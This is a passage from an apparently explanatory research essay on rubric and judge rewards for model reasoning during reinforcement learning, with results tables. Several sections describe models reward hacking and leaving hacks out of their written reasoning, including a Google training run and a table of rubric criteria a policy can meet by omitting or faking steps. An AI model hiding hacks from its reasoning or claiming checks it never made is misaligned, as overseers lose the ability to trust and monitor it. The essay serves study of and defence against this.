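0.5q + 0.5c(q − q₀) = 0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀.

The last term is the same for every piece of reasoning on the same problem, and 0.5(1 + c) is a positive multiplier. Group normalisation removes both, so the advantages are the same as without a judge.

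Training results on programming tests fit the proof.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Executor's result only | 52.28 |
| Prompted judge's score × uplift, plus result | 51.54 |
| Trained quality score, plus result (no uplift) | 51.55 |
| Trained quality score × uplift, plus result (TraceLift) | 54.89 |

The third row is arguably the more serious problem for rubric rewards. Its quality score came from a trained model that rated correct working above a flawed version 99.15% of the time on held-out mathematics problems. Adding this score to the outcome reward, much as RLCER adds its rubric score, still didn't help. Han and colleagues explain that coherent reasoning can still be a poor guide. In one of their examples, the recursive definition of the Fibonacci numbers is correct mathematics, but a program that follows it literally is too slow to pass the tests.

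But a gap of 0.7 points is probably noise. When Han and colleagues measured uplift with five runs of the executor instead of three, which should give a better estimate, the average fell from 54.89 to 53.18. They suggest that the signal became too smooth, but ordinary variation between training runs would explain the drop at least as well. TraceLift's advantage over result-only training is more convincing, because TraceLift did better on all eight tests with all three models they tried.

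The proof makes the evidence against prompted judges look broader than it is. The judge was an old 7-billion-parameter model that gave overall marks for programming plans, and the proof only covers judges whose scores barely vary. With true-or-false criteria, such a judge would mark every merit True and every flaw False. RLCER's filter drops criteria that get the same verdict for every solution, so they can't distort the reward, but the rubric then contributes less. Developers can check for this problem before training, with little compute, by counting how many criteria get different verdicts within a group of solutions.

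### A penalty that changed only the text

Scoring a model's reasoning steps may fail to improve the reasoning. It can also change what the model writes about its reasoning without changing what it does. The judge scores only the text, so the model can escape a penalty either by avoiding the flaw or by not writing it down.

RLCER's reward illustrates the incentives that scoring can create. Suppose a policy can get the right answer to a problem only by guessing from a pattern, and the rubric deducts 0.4 from the rescaled score for guessing.

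| What the policy writes | Answer | Rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, wrong answer | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess, right answer, says it guessed | +1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Guess, right answer, doesn't say so | +1 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty makes silence score higher than admission, but it can't make the honest failure score highest, because a correct answer always outweighs the whole rubric. If the policy could also solve the problem properly, that solution would earn 2 as well, and training would favor whichever the policy already produced more often, the proper solution or the silent one.

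*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which this seems to have happened. A penalty for shortcuts (reward hacks) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

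| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably cheating more by the end, though a developer who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

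The 61% figure measures words rather than hacks. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, apparently in fewer or milder words. A monitor that searches for suspicious terms would therefore have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than a careful reader would.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since training alone can produce that whenever hacks earn a reward. Experiments on earlier models had found the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one run. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

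The starting figure of 11.2% also matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy already shows occasionally, and this model already left some hacks unmentioned. Models with more control over their written reasoning may learn to leave hacks unmentioned sooner. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of that ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. Cheng's account doesn't show that penalties on reasoning gave the model this control.

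### Which criteria invite concealment

Google's case penalized cheating, whereas a rubric for mathematics mostly covers ordinary faults. But RLCER scores the same kind of text. The solution in its digits example is raw working with many revisions. The policy first writes that the digits of 2013 are not consecutive, then rereads the question and concludes that they may come in any order. A criterion that rewards staying on track would discourage the policy from writing down the misreading, even though it led to the correct reading.

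Whether a criterion carries this risk depends largely on whether a solution scores well by saying nothing.

| Criterion | Does silence score well? | How a policy could satisfy it without reasoning better |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the answer, then justifies it (penalty) | Yes | Guess and present the result as derived |
| Avoids tangents (merit) | Yes | Leave out failed attempts |
| Lists cases by hand instead of using a formula (penalty) | Yes | Give only the totals |
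| Checks edge cases (merit) | No | Claim a check that it didn't make |
| Shows the count for each digit set and justifies exclusions (merit) | No | Invent justifications, if the judge doesn't test them |

Criteria for efficiency and focus seem the riskiest of RLCER's categories, because the policy can satisfy them just by deleting text. Criteria for clarity can give readers more information by rewarding defined variables and linked steps, but a tidy account can also hide how the policy really found its answer. With criteria for checking, the risk is that the policy adds a false claim to have checked its work. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the policy to show the check itself, such as the value it substituted and the result.

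A rubric can discourage a model from deleting its working by requiring evidence. If it penalizes unsupported jumps and also rewards a written derivation of the answer, a model that deletes its working escapes the penalty but loses the reward. Rewording a penalty for guessing as a reward for never guessing doesn't help, because a model that shows no working would satisfy either version.

Some flaws are hard for a model to hide because they occur in text it needs to reach its answer. A model can guess without writing anything, but it usually can't carry out a long calculation without writing the intermediate results. Penalizing an error in such a calculation is therefore fairly safe, at least on problems too hard for the model to solve without written steps. On easy problems, the model may not need the steps, so it can change them without affecting its answer.

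TraceLift's uplift partly protects against this. The executor sees only the problem and the planner's text, so leaving out a step the executor needs lowers the reward. Han and colleagues found that reasoning averaged 136 tokens late in training, compared with 166 under the result-only reward, and that the executor did better with the shorter reasoning, so shorter reasoning does not always indicate concealment. But uplift does not reward the planner for including information the executor doesn't need, such as an admission that the planner guessed.

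Sheng and colleagues did not measure whether RLCER made its policy's reasoning less candid. Researchers could test this by planting a usable shortcut in some training problems, such as an answer leaked in the question, and training the policy with and without the criteria it can meet by leaving something out. They could then count how often each policy uses the shortcut and how often its reasoning mentions doing so. No published study of rubric rewards for reasoning seems to have done this.
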